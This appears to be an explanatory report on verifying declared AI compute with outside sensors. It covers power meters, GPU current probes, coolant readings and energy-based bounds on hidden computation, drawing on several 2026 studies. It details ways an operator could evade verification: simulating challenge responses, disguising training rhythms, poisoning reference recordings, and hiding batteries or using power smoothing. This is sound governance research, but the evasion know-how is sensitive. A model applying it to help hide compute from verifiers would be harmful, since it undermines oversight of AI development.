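A recording fails because the operator made it before the verifier chose the test. A live simulation avoids this problem because the operator has to receive the test order before its equipment can carry it out. The operator's software can then calculate the whole table above in a fraction of a second, add realistic noise, and report the results at the right times, while the rack continues a hidden job instead of running the test.

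A shorter deadline wouldn't help, because the software responds much faster than the cooling water it imitates. Each extra channel that the operator controls only adds another formula to the simulation.

If the operator claims that C is the product of matrices A and B, the verifier can pick a random list of numbers, r, and check whether A(Br) equals Cr. This takes far less work than multiplying A and B again. The operator must submit C before learning r, because it could otherwise choose a wrong C that passes. Under that condition, a wrong C passes one check at most half the time, and it passes all five checks that Monfared and colleagues used at most about 3% of the time.

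But the operator must commit to C before it learns r, or it can construct a wrong C that passes. According to *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), a paper on hardware benchmark records, there is "no bound at all" on what can pass the check when someone already knows r. The paper's remedy is to calculate r from a hash of the answer, so that r can't be known until the answer is fixed. A load challenge can't use this remedy, because it has to be issued before the response.

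### Adding an outside sensor

The simulation fails if the verifier reads at least one response with an outside sensor. Suppose the rack is secretly using another 20 kilowatts, so its true power before the order is 80 kilowatts. The verifier then orders the 40-kilowatt test job and uses its own meter to read the rack's power.

| What the operator does | Power it reports | Power on the outside meter |
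|---|---|---|
| Hides nothing and obeys | 60 → 100 kW | 60 → 100 kW |
| Plays an old recording | 60 → 60 kW | 80 → 80 kW |
| Ignores the order and simulates the response | 60 → 100 kW | 80 → 80 kW |
| Pauses the hidden job and obeys | 60 → 100 kW | 80 → 100 kW |
| Obeys, and subtracts the hidden job from the readings | 60 → 100 kW | 80 → 120 kW |

Of the four kinds of cheating, the operator's own readings expose only the recording. An accurate outside meter on this one rack would expose all four without any challenge, since it would read 80 kilowatts when the operator reported 60. The challenge is more useful when the outside meter covers many racks, or when the verifier doesn't know how much power the fans and other equipment use. A constant 20-kilowatt difference might then have an innocent explanation, but a missing 40-kilowatt rise at a moment the verifier chose would be much harder to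 explain.

However, the change alone doesn't expose the operator in the last row, where the power rises by the full 40 kilowatts. To catch this operator, the verifier has to know what the total should be.

A challenge also can't show what happens between tests, so an operator that pauses its hidden job quickly enough may lose only ten minutes a day. The memory challenge deals with this better because the challenger measures how long it takes to bring the block back into the GPU.

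One outside reading doesn't make the other channels trustworthy. If the verifier independently measures only power, the operator can turn on a 40-kilowatt heater, keep running its hidden job and invent the traffic figures. The cooling water could also warm by the expected amount if the heater were in the same loop. To check the traffic, the verifier needs an outside reading of it too.

The network device that Cankaya and colleagues propose might provide a check on the readings. It would sit on every link between the data center and the outside world and store hashes of the data that passes through. The verifier could later ask for any hash to be checked against the original data. The device wouldn't record traffic between racks inside the building, so the test job would have to send its results outside. If those results depended on a random number in the order to run the job, the operator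 couldn't replace them with meaningless data of the same size.

A battery hidden between the computing equipment and the outside meter could also imitate the test job. It could do this by charging at 40 kilowatts for ten minutes, which would store only 6.7 kilowatt-hours. The standard model in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that everything between the equipment and the meter, including any energy storage, passes the power through unchanged. The verifier would have to inspect the wiring, or place its meter so close to the rack that no battery could fit between them.

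### Knowing the right response

The verifier also needs to know what response to expect. Baker and colleagues suggest running the same work on similar hardware in a secure cluster that the verifier trusts, though they warn that secretly modified chips could undermine the comparison. The reference measurements would have to cover every kind of work the operator may declare. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a check that compares a GPU's current with recordings from permitted work. In a test without recordings of prefill, the stage in which a language model reads its prompt, the check flagged all declared prefill as suspicious.

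By late 2026, nobody appeared to have published a test of a challenge that combines power, coolant temperature and network traffic. Monfared and colleagues timed a GPU's answers but did not compare them with outside readings of heat or traffic. The five-minute cooling delay in the example is an assumption, but a trial on a single rack could measure the real delay and how much genuine responses vary from one order to the next. The verifier would need both figures to decide which responses to reject.

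## Can an outside power meter tell what work is running?

If the verifier owns the meter, the operator can no longer invent the power reading. But training and inference can both keep a data center busy, so the verifier has to tell them apart by how the power changes from moment to moment. Three studies tested this between September and November 2026. Two used a probe on a real GPU, and one simulated a meter for a whole data center.

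### The rhythm of training

After the forward and backward passes, each training step ends with an optimizer update, which changes the model's weights and does not happen in inference. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so the GPU's current dips briefly and fluctuates in a different pattern.

Large training runs also have a slower power pattern. Thousands of GPUs work on different data and must combine their results before the next step. They all compute at once, then wait while data moves between them, so their power use rises and falls together. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) estimate in *EasyRider* that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating. Inference may involve fewer servers working in step, which makes its swings smaller, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced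 by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

These swings are large enough to appear on the public grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of measurements by the US utility Dominion that contained a cycle of about 0.4 hertz, or one every 2.5 seconds. The data centers' workload caused it, though engineers at first mistook it for a stability problem in the grid.

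### A clamp around the GPU's cable

A Rogowski coil is a loop of wire that closes around a power cable. When the current in the cable changes, so does its magnetic field, and this produces a voltage in the coil. The verifier can install one without cutting the cable or running any software on the GPU. However, a steady current produces no voltage, so the coil can't measure the total power.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped such a coil around the cables feeding one NVIDIA H200 GPU. Their probe responded only to changes faster than 34 hertz, but it could follow slower changes indirectly because the fast ripple in the current grows and shrinks with the GPU's activity.

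The study used 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, sampled 10 million times a second. The recordings covered 17 language models, each doing inference and three forms of training, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI, such as sorting numbers. A classifier first labeled the work as AI or non-AI, then labeled AI work as training or inference. On models absent from its training data, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

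The classifier was still about 95% accurate at a lower rate of about 38,000 samples a second, because most of the useful information lies below 20,000 hertz.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. The table shows how often two versions of the classifier recognized the training. One version had learned only from ordinary recordings, and the other had also learned from the three disguises not being tested. The ranges reflect differences among the 17 models, and the last column shows how much training slowed for four of them.

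| Disguise | Detection: ordinary recordings only | Detection: three other disguises added | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing training down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing in inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing in inference and training only a small part of the model | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The last disguise was the hardest to detect because the update lasted only about a twentieth of a second, or 1% of each five-second recording. The classifier's measurements described the whole recording, so such a short event barely affected them. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that searches for a single brief dip with the update's pattern, which raised detection to at least 98%. They tuned the rule to cause no new false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did cause some when they tuned it on some recordings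 and tested it on others.

Two features of the experiment made the task easier than it would be in a data center. The researchers adjusted some of the jobs so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. If updates came less often, a monitor would have to watch for longer than five seconds. The inference recordings covered only the stage in which a model reads its prompt, not when it generates text.

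A later test suggests that such a classifier may not work well on unfamiliar workloads. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson rebuilt two versions of the classifier from the published recordings and tested them on new ones. The version trained on disguised workloads caught all three runs in which training was hidden beside inference, but it also labeled every window of prompt reading as training. The version trained without them mislabeled only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed one of the hidden runs. The rebuilt classifier was also less accurate than the original on the original recordings, at 91% instead of 97%, so the test may slightly understate how well the original would perform.

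### One meter for a whole data center

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center with about 83,000 GPUs, each of which would need its own probe to be measured separately. A single meter on the main supply would be far easier to install and guard, but much of the detail in the GPUs' power use is lost before it reaches the meter. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, a GPU can change its power within microseconds, while a facility's power takes roughly 50 milliseconds to follow.

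Kimpson and colleagues therefore looked for the slower cycle of computing and communicating. Facility-scale recordings are proprietary, so they simulated a meter that took 20 readings a second for five minutes. To simulate training, they adapted a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In this model, the GPUs compute for 55–80% of each step and then draw about 30% less power while they communicate. The cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of inference, which they haven't checked against real measurements.

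Real training speeds up and slows down, for instance when a GPU overheats or a network link becomes congested. These changes make it harder to detect with the obvious test, which looks for a strong cycle at one fixed frequency. In the simulation, that test detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 59% when the rhythm typically wandered by 0.1 hertz.

Kimpson and colleagues used a tracker that can follow a moving rhythm. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies. It then chooses one frequency for each piece, so as to get the highest possible score:

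V = (1/36) × [ΣLⱼ(kⱼ) − Σ|kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

Here kⱼ is the index of the frequency chosen in piece j, and Lⱼ is the natural logarithm of how far that frequency stands above the median one. The second sum subtracts one point for each move to a neighboring frequency, 0.0625 hertz away.

Suppose a training rhythm produces a peak 20 times the median, which is worth about 3 points per piece. The tracker loses one point for each step it moves up or down, so it can move one step in every piece and still gain about 2 points each time. Random noise might produce a peak five times the median, worth 1.6 points, but the next such peak could be seven steps away, and the tracker would lose 7 points moving to it, so noise gets a low score.

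At a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of windows without a large training run, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training, even when the rhythm wandered widely.

A modest meter is enough, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, because a cycle that lasts one second has the same average wherever the measurement starts. Ardestani and colleagues report that the power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second, and that the monitoring system samples them only every few seconds. A verifier would therefore have trouble detecting the cycle in those readings, even after securing them against tampering.

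The power swings of some genuine training might also be too slow for the tracker, which searched only between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* gives a range of 0.05 to 1 hertz for large training runs. In a published trace that Jensen and colleagues used, the largest dips came about every 22 seconds, so a 16-second piece wouldn't contain a full cycle. The verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer pieces, but Kimpson and colleagues didn't test this.

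### The price of an irregular rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total. The tracker still caught at least 95% of the five-minute windows at 43 of those settings. Random pauses between steps hid at most 24% of windows, at a setting that made training take 159% longer.

Only one disguise hid most windows, by varying the work in each step so much that no steady rhythm remained. The GPUs lost no time, but the model learned less from the same computing. One version hid 55% of windows and needed 267% more computing to train a model to the same quality. Another hid 73% and needed 93% more computing, or 81% more with better tuning.

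Those figures come from a model with 30 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have many thousands of times more parameters, and nobody has shown that the figures would be similar for them.

A large training run lasts for weeks or months, so the verifier can combine evidence from many windows. One alarm isn't enough, because a day has 288 five-minute windows and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues gave each window a factor of 1/(2√p), where p is roughly the share of 5,000 windows without training that scored at least as high. They multiplied the factors and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000.

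A window with a p of 0.25 leaves the product unchanged, and one with a p of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Five windows with a p of 0.01 would raise it from 1 to 3,125. For an honest operator, the factors average about 1, so the product does not tend to grow however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this test raised three false alarms.

The meter caught every run that used the version of the disguise needing more computing within six hours. With the version needing less, it caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the other 13%, the product didn't tend to grow, so watching longer probably wouldn't have helped. An operator could therefore hide a run from this meter if it accepted the extra computing and its training happened to have a suitable rhythm.

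### Rhythms with other causes

The tracker detects a regular cycle, but loads other than training can also produce one. Kimpson and colleagues also built classifiers that used more features of the power trace and tested them on five simulated loads that weren't training. These included a repeated calculation unrelated to AI, a power controller that switched up and down, and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. The classifiers labeled each load as training at least 97% of the time.

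Some of these causes occur in practice. Power management on a real NVIDIA A100 produced a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz whenever the load varied. A company using a finished model to process a large batch of documents might also produce a regular cycle. The verifier could keep a list of harmless cycles at each site, but an operator that knew the list could adjust its training to match one.

A better detector can't completely solve this, because two workloads that draw the same power at every moment produce identical meter readings. One of the five loads ran every part of training and then discarded each update, so the model never improved. Even a fast probe on the GPU would record the same current as during a genuine update. An operator that wants to hide training has no reason to run such a program, but the example shows that an alarm can't prove that anyone trained a model.

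### Checking for declared work instead

The verifier might not need to recognize training. In the November study, Kimpson tested a monitor that learned only what the operator's declared work looked like and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of training or of disguises.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor repeatedly splits recordings of this work at random measurement values and counts the splits needed to separate each five-second window from the rest. An unusual window takes few splits to separate and gets a high score. The threshold is the score that only 5% of windows in a second set of declared recordings exceed.

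The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows from each of five groups of disguised training. Kimpson then ran it continuously on recordings in which training alternated with declared inference. It caught all 188 hidden episodes, which lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, if we count the 47 in which an alarm was already on when the training began. The other 141 set off a new alarm after a median of 3.0 seconds. This delay can be shorter than one window because a new window starts every second, and a window may look unusual when only part of it contains training.

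During 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one false alarm. The GPU was busy for only 28.5 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no alarms in those minutes, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 6.3 an hour when the GPU is busy. Even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,100 an hour across 10,000 GPUs.

An alarm from this monitor means the work was undeclared, but it may not have been training. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

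The verifier's recordings should cover every kind of declared work and come from several days. A monitor based on four minutes of text generation flagged 29% of text generation from other days. A company that serves many models to changing numbers of users would need far more recordings than this experiment did.

### When the reference recordings contain training

The monitor depends on its reference, which consists of the recordings used to train it on declared work and those used to set its threshold. Mistakes in the reference can cause what Kimpson calls loud or silent failures. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms during declared work, so the verifier knows something is wrong. For example, when both sets of recordings contained only text generation, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle.

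A small change in setup can make the monitor fail silently. Kimpson kept text generation as the monitor's only example of declared work but added idle time to the recordings that set the threshold. The monitor scored idle time as highly unusual, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. It then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. An inspector could cause the same failure by mistake, without anyone cheating.

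An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the verifier records the reference. The threshold is the score that 5% of the reference windows exceed, so once about 5% of them contain training, the threshold rises to the level of training scores. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, about 90 seconds in half an hour, to 340 windows of declared work. The monitor then completely missed a run in which training took place alongside inference.

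If the examples of declared work include training, the monitor learns to treat that training as normal. When 7% of the examples came from training, the monitor missed all training that changed the whole model but still detected all training that changed only a small part of it.

The verifier can test for such failures by running work it knows is training and checking whether the monitor flags it. The table shows how well this would have worked.

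| Problem with the reference | What the monitor did with hidden training | What it did with known training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Caught all 188 episodes | Flagged 100% |
| Idle time affects the threshold but is missing from the examples | Missed all 188 episodes | Flagged 0.17% |
| Training makes up 5% of the recordings that set the threshold | Missed the run alongside inference | Flagged at least 99.66% |
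| Training makes up 7% of the examples | Missed training of the whole model | Flagged none if it changed the whole model, but 100% if it changed a small part |

The test clearly exposes the failure caused by idle time. Whether it exposes the failure caused by training in the threshold recordings depends on which kind of training the verifier uses. Ordinary training looks so different from declared work that it still scores above the raised threshold, so the failure goes unnoticed. Training alongside inference looks more like declared work and scores below the threshold, which reveals the failure.

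Kimpson recommends that the verifier test the monitor with work as similar to the declared work as any hidden job might be. But to do this, the verifier would have to guess what the operator might hide. Such guesses were supposed to be unnecessary with a monitor that needed no examples of training.

Preventing the problem would be better, and Kimpson advises verifiers to witness the reference recordings under conditions where the operator can't train. This is difficult because the operator controls the software on its GPUs. Similarly, nuclear inspectors who compare a warhead with a reference warhead first need to know that the reference is genuine.

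### From altered readings to altered workloads

An operator that controls its own instruments, including the GPUs' built-in counters, can hide training by falsifying their readings. To fool an outside meter, it has to alter the workload so that the equipment actually draws a different amount of power. The disguises in these experiments slowed training by 28–69% or required at least about twice as much computing. Extra computing also takes more time or more GPUs, which gives the verifier more chances to notice it.

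But an operator may be able to remove the slow rhythm much more cheaply. Power companies don't want large power swings on their grids, so data centers have a legitimate reason to smooth them out. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, a US utility, limits a facility's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. A job that repeatedly swung between 35 and 7 megawatts would probably break this limit.

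Ardestani and colleagues used software to smooth the power draw of a large training cluster at Meta. This removed the visible pulses from training and reduced performance by less than 3%. Jensen and colleagues built a rack battery system that turned an abrupt 80% drop in power into a gradual change over tens of seconds. A large enough battery could flatten the load completely.

A facility meter might therefore show no rhythm at a site that is openly training, so a verifier can't treat smooth power as a sign of cheating. If a battery does the smoothing, the verifier can place its meter between the battery and the GPUs, or measure the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Moving the meter wouldn't help if software does the smoothing. A fast probe on each GPU might still detect the optimizer update, but no one appears to have published a test of this on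 a smoothed cluster. Detecting the update also wouldn't show how much training took place, because the energy used per calculation varies, as Kimpson and colleagues found in a separate study.

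## How much hidden computation can a power meter miss?

Some AI rules limit how much computation a developer may use, or require the developer to report it, whatever the type of work. For example, a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). To check such a rule, a verifier has to work out how much computation a data center did. Every operation uses energy, but the energy per operation varies so much that a verifier using a perfectly accurate power meter can still miss a large amount of hidden work.

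### Compute accounting

In compute accounting, the verifier estimates a data center's total computation and subtracts what the declared work explains. If little is left over, the operator can't have done much undeclared work on those machines. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this with outside sensors.

| Method | Estimate of the total | What the declared work explains | Main difficulty |
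|---|---|---|---|
| Count chip-hours | Hours in which chips were active | Declared operations, divided by the number an efficient chip does in an hour | Real efficiency varies |
| Count operations | Measured energy, converted into operations | Declared operations, plus a limited allowance for repeated ones | Energy per operation varies |
| Match power patterns | Hours in which chips were active | Hours whose power pattern fits the declared work | The operator may be able to produce the same pattern in fewer hours |

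Suppose a chip can do at most 1,000 operations an hour, and the verifier assumes that efficient programs reach half of that. An operator that declares 40,000 operations has accounted for 80 hours of chip time. If its programs secretly reach 60% of the maximum, it needs only 67 hours and can use the other 13 for hidden work. But if an honest operator's programs reach only 40%, it needs 100 hours and can't account for 20 of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help honest operators become more efficient, though this would mean sharing technology with a rival.

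Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, which complicates counting operations. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations, but its chips do 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra operations use energy without adding to the declared total, so the verifier has to limit them or allow for them. Banning them would make training much less efficient. Inference normally doesn't repeat operations, so it avoids this problem.

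### Why the energy per operation varies

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues model a chip's power as:

P = rF + P₀

F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy each one uses. P₀ is the overhead, the power that doesn't depend on the number of operations, such as leakage and cooling. The energy per operation is:

r = α × (C / N) × V²

V is the chip's supply voltage, and C is the capacitance of its circuits, which determines how much charge they need to switch. α is the fraction of that capacitance that switches in each clock cycle, and N is the number of operations the chip completes in a cycle. The operator can affect all of these in four ways:

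- **Number format.** Calculations on numbers with fewer bits need less circuitry. In tests of one NVIDIA chip, *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) found a power draw of about 46 watts with 8-bit numbers but 16.75 with 4-bit ones.
- **The numbers themselves.** Fewer circuits switch when a chip multiplies the same values repeatedly. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a test in which an NVIDIA A100 drew 67% more power with random numbers than with fixed ones, although it ran 4% slower. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, also changed only the input data and found power differences of nearly 40%.
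- **Where the data are.** *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses a figure of 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit operation on an H100, and 11.68 picojoules to move one bit to or from memory. Fetching a single 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 360 operations, so a program that reuses each number many times gets more computation from the same energy.
- **Voltage.** Chips change their voltage with their clock speed, typically by about 10% in either direction. Because the voltage is squared, this changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

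The meter measures only total power, so the same reading could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

### Two limits on hidden work

Kimpson and colleagues calculate the most hidden work that could escape a verifier who knows only the total energy used over some period. Let D be the number of declared operations and H the number of hidden ones. If they use a and b units of energy each, and E₀ is the overhead energy, the meter records:

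E = aD + bH + E₀

The verifier knows a only to within a range, from a₁ to a₂, and must accept any total that an honest operator could have produced. The most an honest operator could use is a₂D plus the highest possible overhead. A cheating operator therefore does the declared work as cheaply as possible, at a₁, keeps the overhead as low as possible, and spends the energy it saves on hidden operations at their lowest cost, b₁. If ΔE is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead, the energy limit is:

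H ≤ [(a₂ − a₁)D + ΔE] / b₁

The hidden work also has to fit into the machine's free time. Let M be the number of operations the machine could do in the whole period using the declared number format, and let u = D/M be the share of that capacity the operator declares. The declared work takes up at least a share u of the time, which leaves at most 1 − u. If the hidden work uses a format that runs g times as fast, the time limit is:

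H ≤ g(1 − u)M

The bound, β, is the smaller of these two limits divided by M.

Suppose a machine can do 100 operations in a period and the operator declares 50. Each declared operation uses between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, each hidden one uses 0.8, and the overhead is known exactly. An honest operator could use up to 70 units. A cheating operator can do the declared work with 50 units and use the other 20 for 20 / 0.8 = 25 hidden operations. That is 25% of the machine's declared-format capacity, and it easily fits into the free half of the period.

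The operator also chooses how much work to declare. Declaring more lets it hide more energy use but leaves less time for hidden work. In this example, if declared and hidden work run at the same speed, the energy and time limits are equal when the operator declares two-thirds of the machine's capacity. It can then use the remaining third for hidden work.

### Measurements on the A100

To find realistic values for these quantities, Kimpson and colleagues had an A100 multiply matrices in 60 combinations of number format, memory use and input values. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules, for 8-bit integers that were all zero, to 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible. Number format had the largest effect, typically changing the energy by a factor of 13.5. Input values changed it by a factor of 1.88, and memory use by only 4%, because large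 matrix multiplications reuse their data heavily.

The main result assumes the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, which narrows its energy use to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The hidden operations that used the least energy, on 8-bit zeros, added about 0.51 picojoules each. The A100's overhead varied from 62.9 watts when cold to 96.2 watts just after heavy work, and allowing for 5% measurement error widened the difference to 41.2 watts.

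With these values, the energy limit is 2.14u + 0.26. An A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the time limit is 2(1 − u). The two limits are equal, at 1.16, when the operator declares 42% of the capacity. In this worst case, the verifier can't rule out 1.16 times as many hidden operations as the machine could have done in the whole period using the declared format.

That worst case assumes that overhead is low and that both declared and hidden work use little energy, a combination that may be impossible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested how much work they could hide in practice. In the honest run, an A100 did declared work on numbers that take more energy to process, then sat idle until ten seconds had passed. In the cheating run, it did the same number of declared operations on numbers that take less energy and used the saved energy for hidden 8-bit work.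 A run passed if its energy was no more than three standard deviations above the honest average. With 21.6% of the machine's capacity declared, the cheating run passed while hiding 41% of capacity, though the repeat that used the most energy came within 0.86% of the threshold.

This test involved no forged readings. Protecting a meter from tampering ensures that its energy figure is true, but the verifier still needs other evidence to work out how much computation the energy was used for.

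### What would lower the bound

Kimpson and colleagues work out how far additional conditions would reduce the bound. Each row in the table keeps the conditions above it.

| Condition | What the verifier needs | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| The declared number format is correct | Evidence of the format the operator used | 1.16 |
| The verifier knows the energy cost of the declared work | The code and data, trusted chips to run them on, and the original clock speed and memory use | 0.34 |
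| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a real AI model | A good reason to rule out cheaper work | 0.071 |
| The chip stays warm and keeps its data in memory | A good reason to rule out the overhead of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Running the declared work again lets the verifier measure its energy use directly instead of allowing for the whole range. The bound is 0.34 if the verifier's chips match the operator's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. Three other A100s agreed with the first to within 2–3%, so this is a reasonable assumption for identical chips. A difference of 0.2 picojoules, which might occur between chips from different manufacturers, would raise the bound to about 0.54.

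The verifier also has to know the clock speed, because the operator could otherwise save energy by running the declared work at a lower voltage. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1 even after the work is rerun. The chip could sign a report of its speed, the site could lock its chips to one speed, or an antenna beside the rack might detect the speed from the chip's emissions. None of these methods is ready, so a verifier can't yet rely on any of the smaller bounds.

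The next reduction depends on what the operator wants to hide. Multiplying zeros takes little energy but computes nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues measured part of a real language model, converted to 8-bit numbers and processing real text, and found that each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. The hidden operations in the test that produced the 41% result used only 0.54 picojoules each. At 2.53 picojoules each, the same energy would have supported only about 9% of the machine's capacity. But the measurement covered two configurations of one model, and an operator might find useful work that takes less energy.

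Ruling out a cold chip lowers the bound to 0.059. Most of what remains comes from uncertainty about the overhead, so a trusted way to measure the overhead directly could lower the bound to about 0.030.

We could also assume that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, which Kimpson and colleagues consider likely for training an advanced model. This would lower the first bound from 1.16 to 0.66, or the second from 0.34 to 0.23. Newer chips make this assumption less safe. NVIDIA lists a 4-bit format for training on its Rubin GPU that runs 8.75 times as fast as the 16-bit formats. If that ratio replaced the A100's factor of 2 and nothing else changed, the worst-case bound would rise from 1.16 to about 1.9. This estimate is rough because Rubin's energy use per operation will differ and a 4-bit operation is less precise than a 16-bit one.

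### From one chip to a data center

The calculation assumes that the operator really ran the declared work, which a power meter can't confirm. If the operator in the earlier example declares 50 operations but runs none of them, it can use all 70 units of energy for hidden work, enough for 87 operations instead of 25. Compute accounting therefore depends on a separate check of the declared work, such as rerunning randomly chosen parts of it.

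It also assumes a trusted meter with no measurement error. Kimpson and colleagues used the A100's built-in energy counter, which was reasonable in their laboratory test but would not be for a verifier. Protecting an outside meter is a separate problem, but even a well-protected one would measure more than the chip, and may include processors, fans and power conversion. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that a server with H100s draws about 1 kilowatt per GPU, and that cooling adds between 30% and 110%. A verifier who knew nothing more about a site's cooling would face an uncertainty of 800 watts per GPU, more than the 700 watts an H100 is rated to use. Measuring the cooling separately would remove much of this uncertainty. Metering every chip separately would remove even more, but Baker and colleagues point out that this might require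 a new server design and thousands of measuring devices.

All the measurements come from one chip model, the A100, and even for that model the worst case might be higher than 1.16. The researchers couldn't control the chip's clock speed, which stayed within about 3% throughout the main tests. An operator that can choose the speed could make the energy used by declared work vary more, and might also reduce the energy used by hidden operations.

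Nobody has yet extended the bound to many chips at once, which is harder because the operator can choose how to divide declared and hidden work among them. But if the strictest figure, 0.059, also applied to a site like Meta's, with about 83,000 GPUs, the unexplained computation could equal the full capacity of about 4,900 of them. That is within the range of thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues want verification to cover.

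The bound uses only the total energy, so a verifier who also looks at timing might do better. In the matched-energy test, the cheating run took more than ten seconds once the declared work exceeded about 24% of capacity. If the operator could never declare more than that, the worst case would fall from 1.16 to about 0.77, but faster programs would raise it again. Measuring how power changes over time could also help, because real chips can't vary their speed and power in every way the calculation allows. Kimpson and colleagues leave this for later work, along with combining power with electromagnetic or thermal measurements.

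## What can heat, network traffic and other outside signals show?

If energy readings leave too much room for hidden work, a verifier may want to add other kinds of sensor. A second sensor makes forgery harder if its readings reach the verifier by a separate path. But it adds information about the computation only if it responds to something besides the electricity the chips use, so network traffic is much more useful than heat for this purpose.

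### Heat as a slow copy of power

Baker and colleagues list temperature among the readings that outside sensors could log, but only as a proposal. A verifier could, for example, strap its own ultrasonic flow meter and two thermometers to the outside of a rack's cooling pipes, then calculate the heat from the flow and the temperature rise.

Estimating a rack's power from the flow and temperature of its cooling water could be fairly accurate. If the flow reading is within 1% and each thermometer is within 0.1 K, the combined error for a 100-kilowatt rack that warms its water by 15.9 K is about 1.3 kilowatts, roughly what one or two GPUs draw. The percentage error grows when the rack is less busy, because the water warms less and the same thermometer error is a larger share of the rise.

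The main weakness is speed. A chip's surface may warm within seconds, but a whole cooling loop can take minutes. If the loop has a time constant τ, and the power rises and falls once every T seconds, the swing in the water's temperature shrinks by a factor of:

1 / √(1 + (2πτ/T)²)

Suppose the rack's power swings by 30 kilowatts as its GPUs alternate between computing and communicating. A slow enough swing would change the water's temperature by 4.8 K. The table shows how much of that change remains with a time constant of five minutes.

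| Time for one rise and fall in power | Swing in water temperature |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.0025 K |
| 22 seconds | 0.06 K |
| 10 minutes | 1.5 K |
| 1 hour | 4.2 K |

Training steps often take about a second. Their rhythm can reveal training in a power trace, but the water's temperature would change too slowly to show it, so two jobs with the same average power would look alike.

The delay hardly matters over longer periods. A hidden 40-kilowatt job that runs for ten hours gives off 400 kilowatt-hours of heat, and only about 3.3 kilowatt-hours of that remain in the water and metal when the job stops. This remaining heat soon leaves too. Coolant readings could therefore confirm how much energy a rack used in a day, but would reveal little about the kind of work it did.

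### Two readings with one cause

Power and heat look like separate evidence, but the work affects the heat only through the electricity it uses. In the language of information theory, if W is the work, P an exact record of the power and H the heat, then:

I(W; P, H) = I(W; P)

I is the amount of information that the readings contain about the work. The equation means that someone who already has P learns nothing more about W from H. Real meters have errors, so a second reading helps a little. Averaging two equally accurate readings with unrelated errors reduces the typical error by about 30%.

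In the A100 test by Kimpson and colleagues, the run that hid 41% of the chip's capacity would also have given off an acceptable amount of heat, so even a perfect coolant meter would have missed the hidden work.

A coolant meter is more useful against an operator that tampers with the power measurement. If the operator runs a secret cable around the verifier's power meter to supply another 40 kilowatts, the rack's water still warms by an extra 6.4 K. To hide this warming, the operator would also need a secret way to remove the heat, such as another pipe, which an inspector might find.

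### Infrared images and electricity records

A thermal camera in the server hall could show that a rack was warm when the operator had declared it idle. It would be less useful for liquid-cooled racks, because most of their heat leaves through pipes.

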